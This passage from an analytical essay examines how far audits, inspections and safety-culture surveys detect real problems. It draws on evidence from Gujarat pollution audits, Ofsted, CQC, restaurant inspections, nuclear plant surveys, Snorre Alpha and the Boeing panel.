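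Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants that had kept the ordinary system, where auditors did not know this might happen. The auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% of them over it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. If plants had really been aiming to stay just under the limit, the auditors and engineers would have recorded similar readings.

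Over all pollutants, the results were as follows:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 85% | 67% |
| Engineers' repeat readings | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform thus removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. If every violation the auditors reported was real, the ordinary audits reported roughly 35% of the readings over the limit, and the reformed audits roughly 86%.

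Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new terms. The change therefore was not due to better auditors. The false figures seem to have come mainly from the auditors rather than from plants staging the visits. Auditors arranged their dates with the plant in advance under both systems, so any factory could have switched on its filters for the day, yet most of the original gap disappeared under the new terms.

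Under the ordinary system, an auditor with a reputation for leniency attracts clients. If the two sides agree on the result beforehand, neither has any reason to spend money on measurements. Random assignment stopped plants from choosing lenient auditors or dismissing strict ones, and the flat fee was high enough to cover the work. The repeat readings made it risky to invent a number. Duflo and colleagues argue that these changes depend on each other. Without repeat readings, for example, a plant could still secretly pay its assigned auditor. And if plants kept the right to choose, lenient auditors would still win business even if a central fund paid the fees. The AI Evaluator Forum wants to ban AI companies from paying evaluators fees that depend on the findings. For the same reason, that ban alone would not reproduce the Gujarat reform if the companies still picked their evaluators.

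The researchers tested the reform as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. Some false reporting continued under the new terms. 39% of the auditors' readings for airborne particles were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

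### Preventing harm and detecting it

About six months after the last audits, the Gujarat plants with reformed audits also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, whom the regulator punished most severely, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The researchers measured separately whether auditors told the truth and whether plants polluted less, while most studies of inspections measure only one of the two.

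California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, selects some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. This is good evidence that the inspections made work safer.

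A fall in injuries after inspections isn't evidence that the inspectors saw the true state of the workplaces they visited. An inspector might order a guard for a saw but never learn that the foreman tells new workers to skip their training. The guard would reduce injuries, but the more serious problem would remain. The visit might also alarm a manager into fixing hazards that the inspector missed. Injury figures therefore can't show how much the inspectors detected. That would require an independent list of the hazards at each site, like the engineers' readings in Gujarat.

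Citing a problem doesn't always get it fixed either. Chen and Dillender examined 14 kinds of nursing home citations. Some led to lasting improvements in the relevant care, but those with vaguer criteria and smaller fines had little effect. A citation for poor safety culture would presumably have vaguer criteria than most.

### From hand-washing to culture

All these experiments measured things that someone could count. What staff tell a visitor about safety culture is harder to score, but, like hand-washing, it is something people can change immediately and easily. An employee who believes that deadlines always take priority can still tell a visitor that safety comes first. One would therefore expect a strong observer effect in interviews. Unlike with hand-washing, the effect could also work in the opposite direction, since an engineer whose manager has ignored her warnings for a year may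 be franker with an outsider than in a staff meeting.

Notice may affect interviews more than it affected the Danish checklists. A few weeks' warning gives the host time to choose and brief the interviewees, though it will not change assumptions that took years to form. The Danish trial did not examine safety culture, so its results can't show whether notice has this larger effect.

The lessons about pay are harder to apply fully to culture assessments. An outside body could assign and pay the assessors, as the researchers in Gujarat did with auditors, but the assessors' work would be harder to check. The engineers could return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant, whereas two honest assessors can interview the same people and disagree about a company's culture. An assessor who softens an opinion to please the client is therefore unlikely to be caught.

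Visitors can, however, use the method behind most of these studies by asking for records from days when nobody was visiting. Staff rosters and repair logs from an ordinary month are much harder to stage than a tour, unless the host is willing to falsify them. Comparing them with records from the week of the visit may also reveal something about the culture. If the nurses on a ward all say that clean hands matter, but the dispensers get heavy use only when an auditor is in the hallway, then clean hands are what Schein would call an espoused value and not yet a habit.

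## Whether inspection ratings agree with each other and with outcomes

By measuring pollution again at the same plants, the engineers in Gujarat could show that auditors had misreported it. Most inspections end in a rating that nobody checks this way. How much to trust that rating depends partly on its reliability, the extent to which a different inspector would have given the same one. It also depends on its validity, which is how well it tracks what it is meant to measure, such as how safe a hospital is for its patients.

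A rating with low reliability can't have high validity. When one inspector passes a school and another fails it, one of them is wrong, so two inspectors who disagree about 20% of schools must be wrong in at least 10% of their combined judgements. But high reliability doesn't guarantee high validity, because two inspectors may agree about every school and be wrong about all of them, for instance if they watched the same rehearsed lessons.

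Inspectors can also become more reliable by asking simpler questions. *The nuance of reliability studies* (2019), by England's school inspectorate, Ofsted, points out that inspectors might agree more often if they only went through a standard list of yes-or-no questions, but that most people wouldn't think this a good way to assess education.

### Two inspectors in the same school

In the 2015/16 school year, Ofsted tested the reliability of its one-day "short inspections", in which an inspector either confirms a school's existing good rating or calls for a full inspection. According to Ofsted's *Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (2017), two inspectors visited each school in the test. They met the headteacher together but were supposed to work separately for the rest of the day. Each had to email a decision to the regional office before they compared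 notes.

The two inspectors reached the same decision in 22 of 24 schools (92%). They would have agreed on some schools by chance, since there were only three possible decisions (still good, possibly outstanding, or no longer clearly good). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was high, at about 0.8.

Ofsted had hoped to test about 80 schools, but some headteachers declined and Ofsted often had no second inspector to send. With only 24 schools, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from roughly 74% to 98%. The inspectors also weren't always independent. In one school they had to do everything together and discussed their decision before making it. Schools Week's *Ofsted double inspection pilot thwarted after inspectors spoke frequently* reported that two pairs in an earlier pilot had each handed in a shared verdict. Tes, a magazine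 for teachers, objected that schools worried more about the inspectors Ofsted hires on contract, none of whom took part.

The notes inspectors made during the day are more useful for judging site visits than the final figure. By mid-morning, when the main evidence was often the meeting with the school's leaders, 20 pairs of inspectors had both noted a view, and only 15 of those pairs agreed. Three of the five disagreements disappeared as the inspectors visited lessons and talked to more people. In one of the other two schools, both inspectors had listened to the same leaders together. One thought the leadership was strong enough that the school might be outstanding, while the other wasn't sure the school was still good. A full inspection rated it good. Ofsted also mentions four schools whose leaders gave an unreliable account of standards. Visitors who talk mostly to management are therefore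 relying on the evidence that inspectors found hardest to agree on.

Eleven of the 24 schools went on to a full inspection, and six of those lost their good rating. One-day visits can evidently detect some decline. But nobody fully inspected the other 13 schools, so the study can't show how many declining schools both inspectors passed. Ofsted acknowledged that it had tested only reliability, and wrote that the favourable result would be "largely irrelevant" if what inspectors look at had little to do with a school's quality.

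### Agreement among hospital inspectors

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, inspects hospitals with teams that include doctors, nurses, managers and patient representatives. In *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016) asked 286 members of these teams to give ten short extracts from inspection reports one of four ratings, from inadequate to outstanding, and to decide whether each extract was mainly about safety, effectiveness, caring, responsiveness or leadership.

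Inspectors agreed much more on how good the care was than on which category the evidence belonged to. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, individual inspectors averaged about 0.79 for the ratings and 0.34 for the categories. Agreement on ratings varied a lot between extracts. 93% of the inspectors rated one extract "good", while they split almost evenly between "good" and "requires improvement" on another.

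Leadership, the category closest to safety culture, caused the most trouble. A medical director who had served on an inspection team complained that there was very little quantitative data about it and that the rating was "based particularly on what one hears". Another inspector described an argument over a department that had had three "never events" (serious incidents that should never happen) in six months. One colleague asked how anyone could call such a department good. Another replied that its measures to prevent a repeat were the best he had ever seen. Both had the facts right but disagreed about whether a rating should reward a good response to failure.

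Everyone in the survey read the same text, so the survey tested only how inspectors interpret evidence. On a real visit, inspectors also collect the evidence, and two who go to different wards may find different things.

Boyd and colleagues also simulated teams by combining the individual answers, mostly by majority vote. Teams of five scored 0.85 for ratings and 0.55 for categories, so larger teams are more reliable. For a hidden problem, however, a majority vote can make a team more reliable and less accurate at the same time. Suppose a hospital has a serious problem that each inspector has a 20% chance of noticing, independently of the others:

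| | Chance of finding the problem | Chance that two of them reach the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Single inspector | 20% | 68% |
| Team of five, majority vote | 6% | 89% |

The teams agree more often because they nearly always miss the problem. If a team instead followed up any concern raised by at least one member, it would have a 67% chance of finding the problem, but it would also raise more false alarms. It may therefore help to check whether a visiting team's report includes individual members' concerns or only what they all agreed on.

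### Strict inspectors, tired inspectors and familiar ones

Inspectors who use the same form can still differ a great deal in how strict they are. *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004) analysed 167,574 routine restaurant inspections in Tennessee, where all inspectors had the same initial training and scored restaurants out of 100. Among the 190 inspectors with at least 100 inspections each, average scores ranged from 69 to 92. Jones and colleagues thought regional differences in restaurant quality were unlikely to explain much of this variation.

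The inspector's schedule matters too, though less. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) studied thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cite fewer violations as the day goes on and when a visit might make them finish work late. Inspectors cite more if the previous place they inspected had bad or worsening results.

An earlier draft, Ibanez and Toffel's *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017), gives the size of each effect. Each additional inspection in a day reduced citations by 3.15%, and the risk of overrunning the shift reduced them by 5.07%. Each extra violation at the previous establishment raised the count at the next one by 1.51%. Inspectors found an average of 2.4 violations per visit, according to Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations* (2018).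 An inspector would therefore cite only about 0.3 fewer violations on the fifth visit of the day than on the first.

Ibanez and Toffel estimated that inspectors nationwide would detect 11% more violations if the effect of the previous visit were twice as strong and the effects of the daily schedule disappeared. The estimate assumes that the extra citations would be for real violations that inspectors would otherwise overlook. But an inspector who has just come from a filthy restaurant may simply be harsher about the next one, and that is hard to rule out without a second inspection of the same kitchen on the same day.

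Similar influences appear in private audits of working conditions. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits by one large firm at nearly 6,000 suppliers. They compared audits of the same supplier by different teams, so lasting differences between suppliers don't distort the results. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

| Difference between audits | Violations reported |
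|---|---|
| One of the auditors has audited the supplier before | 4% fewer |
| The supplier or its agent pays, not the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The team's best-trained member has taken one more course | 2% more |
| All-female team compared with all-male team | 5% more |
| Mixed team compared with all-male team | 7% more |

Reports were also longer when the most experienced auditor had more years in the job, but each extra year added less than the one before. Unannounced audits found 0.2 more violations than announced ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

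The effect of who pays is in the same direction as in the Gujarat experiment, but much smaller. The effect of returning auditors has at least two possible causes. The auditors may look for the same things as last time, or they may have become friendly with the managers. Either would be a problem for an organization that invites the same assessors back every year.

Better teams would improve reports a little, but effects of 4% or 8% are too small to explain the worst failures. Short and colleagues mention a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 as meeting a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows.

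### Confidence after an interview

Assessing a culture relies heavily on conversation, and people can leave a conversation feeling they have learned something when they haven't. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) demonstrated this with 76 students. Each interviewed another student for 20 minutes, asking whatever they liked within the rules of their group, and then predicted that person's average grade for a particular semester, having also seen the person's earlier grades. Most then made the same kind of prediction for someone they hadn't met, using only background information and earlier grades.

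The students predicted grades more accurately for people they hadn't met (a correlation of 0.61 with actual grades) than for people they had interviewed (0.31). If they had simply copied down the earlier grade average, the correlation would have been 0.65. Dana and colleagues call this dilution, meaning that irrelevant details weaken the influence of good information.

People are good at fitting almost any answer into a coherent story. In one group, the interviewees secretly stopped answering truthfully halfway through. Interviewers could ask them only questions with two possible answers, and the interviewees picked one using a rule based on the first letters of the question's last two words. None of the interviews broke down. Afterwards, the interviewers in this group were just as likely as the others to say they could infer a lot about the person and had learned something useful for their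 prediction.

In a second experiment, students watched recorded interviews in which the answers were either all truthful or all random. They mistook 19 of the 32 random interviews for truthful ones, even after learning that half the recordings were random. This time the interviews did not make predictions better or worse. In a third experiment, 57% of 169 students thought that even a random interview would help them more than no interview.

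The people guessing grades were students rather than trained inspectors, and the first experiment had only five interviewees. Earlier grades also predict later ones unusually well, and a visitor assessing safety culture seldom has a record that predicts as well. So the results don't show that site visitors would do better without interviews.

Visitors may also want to learn one fact that the records leave out, such as that a technician copied last month's test results instead of running the test. Dana and colleagues accepted that an interview could in theory be valuable for revealing such rare facts, even if it made ordinary predictions worse. They doubted that interviewers would be good at spotting them without also raising false alarms, but their experiments didn't test this.

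Readers of a visit report can follow up a specific claim, such as "Two technicians told us that they skip the monthly test," by checking whether it is true. An impression such as "Staff seemed sincerely committed to safety" is the kind of conclusion that students drew just as confidently from random answers as from real ones.

### Ratings and outcomes

One way to test validity is to compare ratings with other evidence about the same organizations. The CQC used to calculate a risk score for every hospital trust (an organization that runs one or more public hospitals) from about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, staff surveys and whistleblowers' reports. Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, compared these scores with the results of 103 later inspections:

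| | Rated good or outstanding | Rated inadequate or requires improvement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk score | 11 | 39 | 50 |
| Low-risk score | 10 | 43 | 53 |

Inspectors gave a poor rating to 78% of the trusts with a high-risk score and 81% of those with a low-risk score, so the score did not distinguish poorly rated trusts from the rest. It may have been slightly better at identifying the worst trusts. Of the 27 trusts in the highest of six risk bands, 6 (22%) were rated inadequate, compared with 7 of the other 76 (9%). However, the score was not a statistically significant predictor of an inadequate rating either.

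Griffiths and colleagues assumed the inspection ratings were correct and concluded that the CQC couldn't use the score to decide where to send inspectors. There is good reason to suspect the score, because it gave every indicator the same weight, so staff flu vaccinations could count as much as deaths. But the table would look much the same if the score had been sound and the inspectors' ratings flawed, or if each had measured something real that the other missed.

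Jones and colleagues identified 49 restaurants in Tennessee that had caused outbreaks of food poisoning. These restaurants had scored an average of 81.2 at their last routine inspection, compared with 82.2 for all inspections, and the difference was not statistically significant. Diners could therefore learn little about the risk of an outbreak from a restaurant's inspection score.

The way inspectors calculated the scores may partly explain this. The 12 most common violations were things like dirty floors and worn walls, and none was on the official list of critical hazards. Inspectors found at least one critical violation in 44% of the inspections that scored above 80. The two most common critical violations, in toxic item storage and staff hygiene, had been more frequent at restaurants that later had outbreaks, though 49 restaurants are too few to be sure. If that pattern is real, the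 inspectors had noticed something important, but the total score obscured it by combining it with less serious violations.

Other ratings do better. Chen and Dillender, for example, found that patients were more likely to survive in nursing homes with better inspection ratings.

### What outcomes can't settle

A weak link between ratings and outcomes doesn't prove that the ratings are bad, because outbreaks are rare and health departments never hear of many cases. Tennessee had about 13,000 restaurants, so 49 outbreaks in roughly four years is about one per 1,000 restaurants a year. Even a kitchen with ten times the usual risk would have no outbreak in about 99 years out of 100.

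Noise in either measure weakens the correlation that researchers observe. The standard formula for the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the true correlation between safety and ratings is 0.6, and the reliabilities are 0.8 for ratings and 0.3 for outcomes, researchers will on average observe a correlation of only 0.29. With 49 outbreaks, they could easily fail to detect it. This is a fair defence of inspections, but it shows only that they might be valid.

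Outcomes can also make a good organization look bad. The best hospital in a city, for example, may have more deaths because it attracts the sickest patients. Researchers usually adjust for how ill patients are, but critics doubt that this is enough. Doyle, Graves and Gruber used ambulance referral patterns to get round this problem in *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality*.

A good inspection can make its own score a worse predictor of outcomes by prompting repairs. If an inspector finds a broken fridge and the owner replaces it, the restaurant has a low score and no outbreak. Tennessee restaurants that scored below 60 improved by an average of 16 points at the next routine inspection. Some of that improvement was probably a return to normal after an unusually bad day, but some presumably came from repairs.

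For safety culture, the most important objection to judging inspection ratings by outcomes is that inspectors may see hazards that haven't yet hurt anyone. A locked fire exit harms nobody until there is a fire, so a factory can have a perfect safety record despite a hazard that could kill people. This is a good reason to send inspectors, but injury figures can't show whether inspectors find such exits.

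Inspectorates could also check by picking a random sample of the organizations that passed and having a team that doesn't know the first result examine them far more thoroughly. Ofsted could have done this with full inspections of some of the 13 schools that both inspectors had passed.

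## Safety-culture surveys and interview-based assessments

In formal assessments of safety culture, one team collects evidence in several ways and checks whether the results agree before drawing a conclusion. Sending a second team to re-examine the organization is more expensive, and few inspectorates do it.

### How a formal assessment works

The IAEA's guide *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) describes five methods: questionnaires, interviews, focus groups, observation and document review. A questionnaire can reach the whole workforce anonymously, but assessors can't ask respondents what they meant by an answer such as "somewhat agree". Interviews allow such follow-up questions, but they reach far fewer people and aren't anonymous to the interviewer. Focus group members help one another remember events, though a junior technician may not want to contradict a senior one.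 Documents record what the organization decided, and observation shows whether people act on those decisions, at least when they are being watched.

Suppose 90% of a plant's staff agree that they can stop a job they think is unsafe. The assessors would ask for the records of stopped jobs and ask interviewees what happened to the last person who stopped one. If the records show no stoppage in two years and nobody can remember one, the 90% probably reflects what people think the right answer is, but a team that used only the questionnaire would have reported it as a strength.

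Assessors also compare groups of staff. The IAEA's *Safety Culture Perception Survey*, a sample report for an invented plant, starts by breaking down the respondents by department, type of work and whether they supervise others. Comparisons between managers and workers need some care, because assessors often question them differently. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* draws on six years of American assessments that combined a survey with one-to-one interviews for managers and focus groups for the workforce. If managers and workers give different accounts in such an assessment, part of the difference may come from the setting.

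The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also draws conclusions about culture from its ordinary inspections. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) describes how this worked around 2010. Inspectors who found a shortcoming could label it with an underlying weakness, such as poor control of maintenance work. Four or more findings with the same label within twelve months counted as a theme, and the NRC raised a formal issue if it was concerned about the plant's efforts to address the theme. Staff can't rehearse for this method, but it only works after several things have gone wrong. At plants with the most serious performance problems, the NRC expects an independent assessment of safety culture, and its own inspectors can add interviews and focus groups.

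### When the questionnaire and the interviews disagree

In 2009, Norway's national safety authority gave the National Rail Administration, which managed the country's track, a three-year authorization on condition that it improve its safety management and culture. The administration hired the consultancy DNV to assess the culture in 2010 and 2011, and DNV compared the results of questionnaires and interviews. Rolfsen (2012), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, reports that about three quarters of the staff answered the questionnaires. Over the two rounds, DNV also held more than 200 interviews, each lasting a little over an hour.

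On the questionnaire, employees gave the organization high marks for reporting incidents. Interviewers learned only through follow-up questions that employees reported technical faults and other companies' mistakes, but not their own or their colleagues' mistakes. They thought it disloyal to report a colleague and feared punishment. The high marks may have been sincere, since people who reported every broken signal could reasonably say that they reported problems.

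In the managers' questionnaire, questions that included the word "safety" got high scores with little variation, while questions on related matters that avoided the word got lower and more varied scores. When DNV asked the managers about this, they typically answered that the word set off an "organisational reflex". One interviewee, asked what would cause the next big rail accident in Norway, said it must be something natural. DNV concluded that people in the organization assumed it was safe because it had so many rules and barriers.

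As the first round of interviews was ending, empty freight cars rolled out of a shunting yard and down to the port of Oslo, killing three people. The immediate cause was a simple misunderstanding. DNV delivered its report several months later, so the accident may have sharpened its conclusions. But Rolfsen writes that the team had suspected complacency from very early in the study, and the pattern in the questionnaire did not depend on anyone's interpretation of the accident. The interviews had revealed a general weakness, but not the specific risk that freight cars might run away from that yard.

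The questionnaire score for reporting was high again in 2011, but the interviews still contradicted it, so the survey alone would have been misleading both times.

### How well survey scores predict safety

Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, give a better idea than one railway can of how surveys perform in general. Morrow and colleagues summarize three, all of which found that a better safety climate went with fewer accidents. Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace safety*, found an average correlation of −0.39 between an organization's safety climate and its accidents and injuries across six studies. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety climate and injuries*, found −0.24 across eleven. Clarke (2006) found a correlation with a strength of 0.22 in studies that looked back at accidents and 0.35 in the few that followed people forward.

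These figures are corrected for noise in the measurements, so the raw scores an assessor sees will usually predict less well. Correlations with how safely employees said they behaved were larger, between 0.43 and 0.61. These are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same person often filled in both parts of the questionnaire, and someone who wants to look good can skew both sets of answers.

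A correlation between safety climate scores and injuries also doesn't show which came first. Staff who have just seen a colleague hurt may give their employer lower scores. Beus and colleagues separated studies that measured climate before injuries from those that measured it afterwards, and found that injuries predicted an organization's climate better than climate predicted injuries. A poor score therefore partly reflects past accidents, which a visitor could have looked up.

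The best evidence from a single industry comes from Morrow and colleagues, who worked for the NRC and the US nuclear operators' own institute. In the summer of 2010, 2,876 people at 63 of the 65 American nuclear power sites answered a survey about safety culture. The researchers compared each site's average score with its performance in the same year and the next:

| Measure of poor performance | Correlation with survey score, 2010 | Correlation with survey score, 2011 |
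|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety allegations made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings labelled with an underlying weakness | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Level of extra NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
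| Accidents that injured staff | 0.01 | −0.25 |

With 63 sites, a correlation of −0.25 or weaker could easily be due to chance. Still, nearly all the figures are in the expected direction, so the survey was measuring something relevant. The 2010 figures are harder to interpret because they cover the whole calendar year, including some shutdowns that happened before staff filled in the survey.

A correlation of −0.27 implies that about 59% of the sites in the lower half of survey scores would be in the half with more shutdowns the following year, compared with 50% if the survey had no predictive value. (This assumes that both measures follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true of shutdowns.) The other 41% would have fewer shutdowns than the typical site, and 41% of the sites in the half with more shutdowns would have had above-average survey scores.

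A difference of this size should change a reader's estimate only a little. Suppose a low score were 59% likely in a company with a serious hidden problem and 41% likely in one without. A reader who first put the chance of such a problem at 30% would raise it to 38% after a low score and lower it to 23% after a high one. The high score would be about as reassuring as the clean visit in the earlier illustration, which lowered the same estimate to 22%.

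Questions about personal responsibility, such as whether it is "my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", were the weakest predictors. The average answer was 6.54 out of 7, which left little variation to correlate with any outcome. The best predictors were questions about whether people at the plant noticed problems and reported them promptly. Sites with low scores on these had more allegations in the same year (a correlation of −0.41) and in the next (−0.48). People seem to give more informative answers about what happens around them than about their own principles, which matters for interviews too.

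Morrow and colleagues also combined the survey's nine topics into a formula for each outcome. In 2010, most of these formulas seemed to explain between a quarter and a half of the differences between sites, but with nine topics and only 63 sites, a formula can fit well by chance. After the standard correction for this, the formula still explained 39% of the variation in allegations in 2011, but almost none of the variation in inspection findings or extra oversight.

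The survey can miss hidden problems mainly because it averages people's answers. The published statistics imply that only about 5% or 6% of the variation in individual answers was between sites. The rest was between people at the same site, so a site's average hides a lot of disagreement. In the company of 2,000 where 60 people know about a serious problem, a sample of 46 (the average number of respondents per site) would include one or two of them. Even if all 2,000 answered and those 60 each gave scores two points lower than they otherwise would, the company's average would fall by only 0.06 points.

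The study also didn't include a disaster, since no American plant had one in those two years. It shows that surveys can help predict shutdowns and corrosion, but the evidence on whether they would help predict a rare catastrophe consists of single cases.

### A survey before the Snorre Alpha blowout

The best-known case is Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On 28 November 2004, gas escaped from a well and rose to the surface under the platform. Lindberg's *Blowout on Snorre A* describes how workers sent to find out why the alarms were going off saw the sea "boiling" with gas. Helicopters evacuated most of the 216 people on board, and 35 stayed to fight the leak. The next morning they pumped the last of their heavy mud into the well, and the flow stopped. Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority concluded that only chance and favourable circumstances had prevented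 a major accident.

Researchers had surveyed the platform's safety culture in 2003, before the blowout. The survey asked staff to rate their agreement with statements on a five-point scale, and the results were favourable. In *Assessing safety culture* and a 2009 article, *Safety culture assessment: a mission impossible?*, Antonsen compared these results with the reports of two investigations after the blowout, and found that the reports described nearly the opposite. Antonsen concluded that such surveys have little value for predicting accidents.

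The blowout began with a plan to reuse part of an old, damaged well. As workers pulled out a length of pipe, it acted like a piston and sucked gas up from the reservoir. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak*, the internal inquiry at Statoil, the platform's operator, blamed inadequate planning, a poor appreciation of the risk and a failure to follow the company's own governing documents. A later and more extensive analysis found weaknesses in "organisation, management, systems and work processes", as Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005) reports. (Statoil has since changed its name to Equinor.)

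A questionnaire given on the platform was unlikely to detect most of this. Lindberg reports that investigators counted 28 breaches of requirements, 21 of which happened onshore while the company was planning the work. Offshore staff could have answered every question accurately without knowing anything about the quality of an onshore engineer's risk assessment. The decision to reuse the well also came about a year after the survey. General questions about whether safety comes first can't show whether people will check a particular plan properly.

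Staff ratings may also have depended on what people compared their platform with. After the blowout, the chief safety delegate, Anders Lothe, said that Snorre Alpha had long been driven "like a supercharged car" with too little maintenance, under its previous owners as well as Statoil. Someone who has worked for years in such a place may consider it normal and rate it as good. But Lothe's remark also suggests that, if he already held this view in 2003, at least one person on board could have described the problem to an interviewer who asked.

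### Does hindsight explain the difference?

Unlike the survey respondents, the investigators knew that the operation had gone wrong. Such knowledge tends to make people judge earlier decisions more harshly and see the danger as more obvious. The contrast that Antonsen found might therefore be due as much to hindsight in the investigations as to weaknesses in the survey.

This probably affected the judgement of the culture. Bye, Rosness and Røyrvik (2015), in *‘Culture’ as a tool and stumbling block for learning*, studied how Norway's petroleum regulators used the word "culture". The regulators' accident reports typically applied it to organizations with many rule violations, and then sometimes used the poor culture to explain those violations, which is close to circular. If "poor culture" in an investigation mostly means "many violations", it needn't contradict a survey in which staff said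 they cared about safety.

Judgments of rule-breaking also depended on the outcome. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) point out that the crew who stayed on board broke several safety regulations when they restored the main power to run the mud pumps. A spark could have ignited the gas, but that didn't happen, the pumps worked, and the regulator praised the crew's commitment. If the platform had exploded, the same decision would probably have appeared in the report as a terrible example of its culture.

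The planning failures are harder to attribute to hindsight. Many breached written requirements, such as those on the barriers that keep a well under control, and the earliest dated from more than a year before the blowout. A competent auditor who had read the plans on 27 November 2004 could have found at least some of them. Similar failures occurred on another Statoil platform, Gullfaks C. After a well incident there in 2010, the regulator found serious and systematic shortcomings in the planning and said the company had not learned enough from Snorre Alpha, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *Code red*.

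Nobody has searched as thoroughly through the plans of a platform with similar survey scores and no blowout. Such a search might have found 25 breaches there too, and then the 28 on Snorre Alpha would do little to explain why the gas escaped. That comparison would change my reading of the evidence, but without it, hindsight probably explains part of the harsh verdict on the culture and much less of the verdict on the planning.

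Even without hindsight, one favourable survey before one near-disaster is unsurprising. If surveys predict blowouts about as well as they predict reactor shutdowns, roughly four in ten of the worse platforms would have above-average scores. Snorre Alpha shows that a platform with a good score can still have serious trouble, but one case can't show that scores carry no information.

### A second case, in a helicopter squadron

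*'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) reports a survey of a Dutch air force helicopter squadron, conducted only weeks before one of its helicopters hit a light post while taxiing in 2013. The survey used 28 sets of five descriptions rather than a five-point scale. Each description matched a stage of maturity from "pathological" to "generative", and staff chose the one in each set that best fitted their squadron. Thirty-one of the 76 staff replied.

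Most respondents described a mature culture. For example, 63% chose a description in which the squadron trusts its crews to recognize when following a rule might not be right. The accident investigators then blamed the crew for deviating from procedures. The crew had turned down a parking spot they thought unsafe, carried on without the ground marshaller and turned without the required clearance. The co-pilot saw the post but didn't mention it, because he thought it was far enough away.

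The title's claim that the assessments "inversely predict" outcomes goes further than one accident allows. The researchers also used their own judgement to assign each finding in the accident report to a stage of maturity. They classed the co-pilot's irritation with the marshaller as pathological, for instance, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a bad mood. The two accounts may also both be true, because a squadron can trust its crews' judgement, as the survey indicated, and still have a crew whose judgement fails. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues tried to limit hindsight bias by using every finding in the report, but this can't remove any bias that the investigators had when they wrote it.

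The answers that didn't fit the overall picture may offer the more useful lesson. The researchers summarized each question by its most common answer. On one question about rule-breaking, 32% chose a description in which management doesn't always keep its word when there is an operational advantage to gain. On learning from incidents, 39% said that nothing changes. The investigators later noted that another helicopter had hit a container while taxiing three years earlier. An assessor who followed up on these answers in a few interviews, asking which incidents had changed nothing, might have heard about that collision.

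### The expert panel on Boeing

The largest recent assessment of this kind, at Boeing, came only after two of the company's 737 MAX airliners had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020 Congress ordered an expert review of the safety culture at manufacturers to which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some of its checks, and the panel began work in 2023. Before publishing its report on Boeing in February 2024, the panel examined more than 4,000 pages of documents and seven surveys, held over 250 interviews and met employees at six of the company's sites.

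On paper, Boeing's safety management system followed the international and American frameworks, but in interviews the panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the organization. Many employees could not explain the company's safety-culture programme or say which of its several reporting channels they should use. Some, including engineers whom Boeing paid to check aircraft on the FAA's behalf, doubted that they could report a problem without suffering for it. Boeing had reorganized the management of these engineers to protect them from pressure, but the panel thought that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings.

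The interviews revealed whether people understood and trusted the procedures, which no procedure could show. Interviews suited this problem because doubts about the procedures were widespread. If even one employee in 20 would have voiced them, interviewers would almost certainly have heard them many times in 250 random interviews.

The experts' 250 interviews were much less suited to finding a particular defect. In September 2023, while the experts were at work, employees at a Boeing factory opened a panel in the side of a new 737 MAX and closed it without the four bolts that held it in place, leaving no record of the job. The panel blew out in flight on an Alaska Airlines aircraft on 5 January 2024, and nobody died. The experts had no mandate to investigate individual incidents, and it would be unfair to expect them to have met the few people who knew about the bolts.

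The panel's success is also weak evidence of how often such assessments detect trouble that nobody suspects. Its members arrived after two crashes, several official inquiries and years of press coverage, so they had good reason to look hard. Employees may also have found it easier to criticize the company after so many others had. A panel that interviewed 250 people at Boeing in 2016, before the crashes, would have been a far better test.

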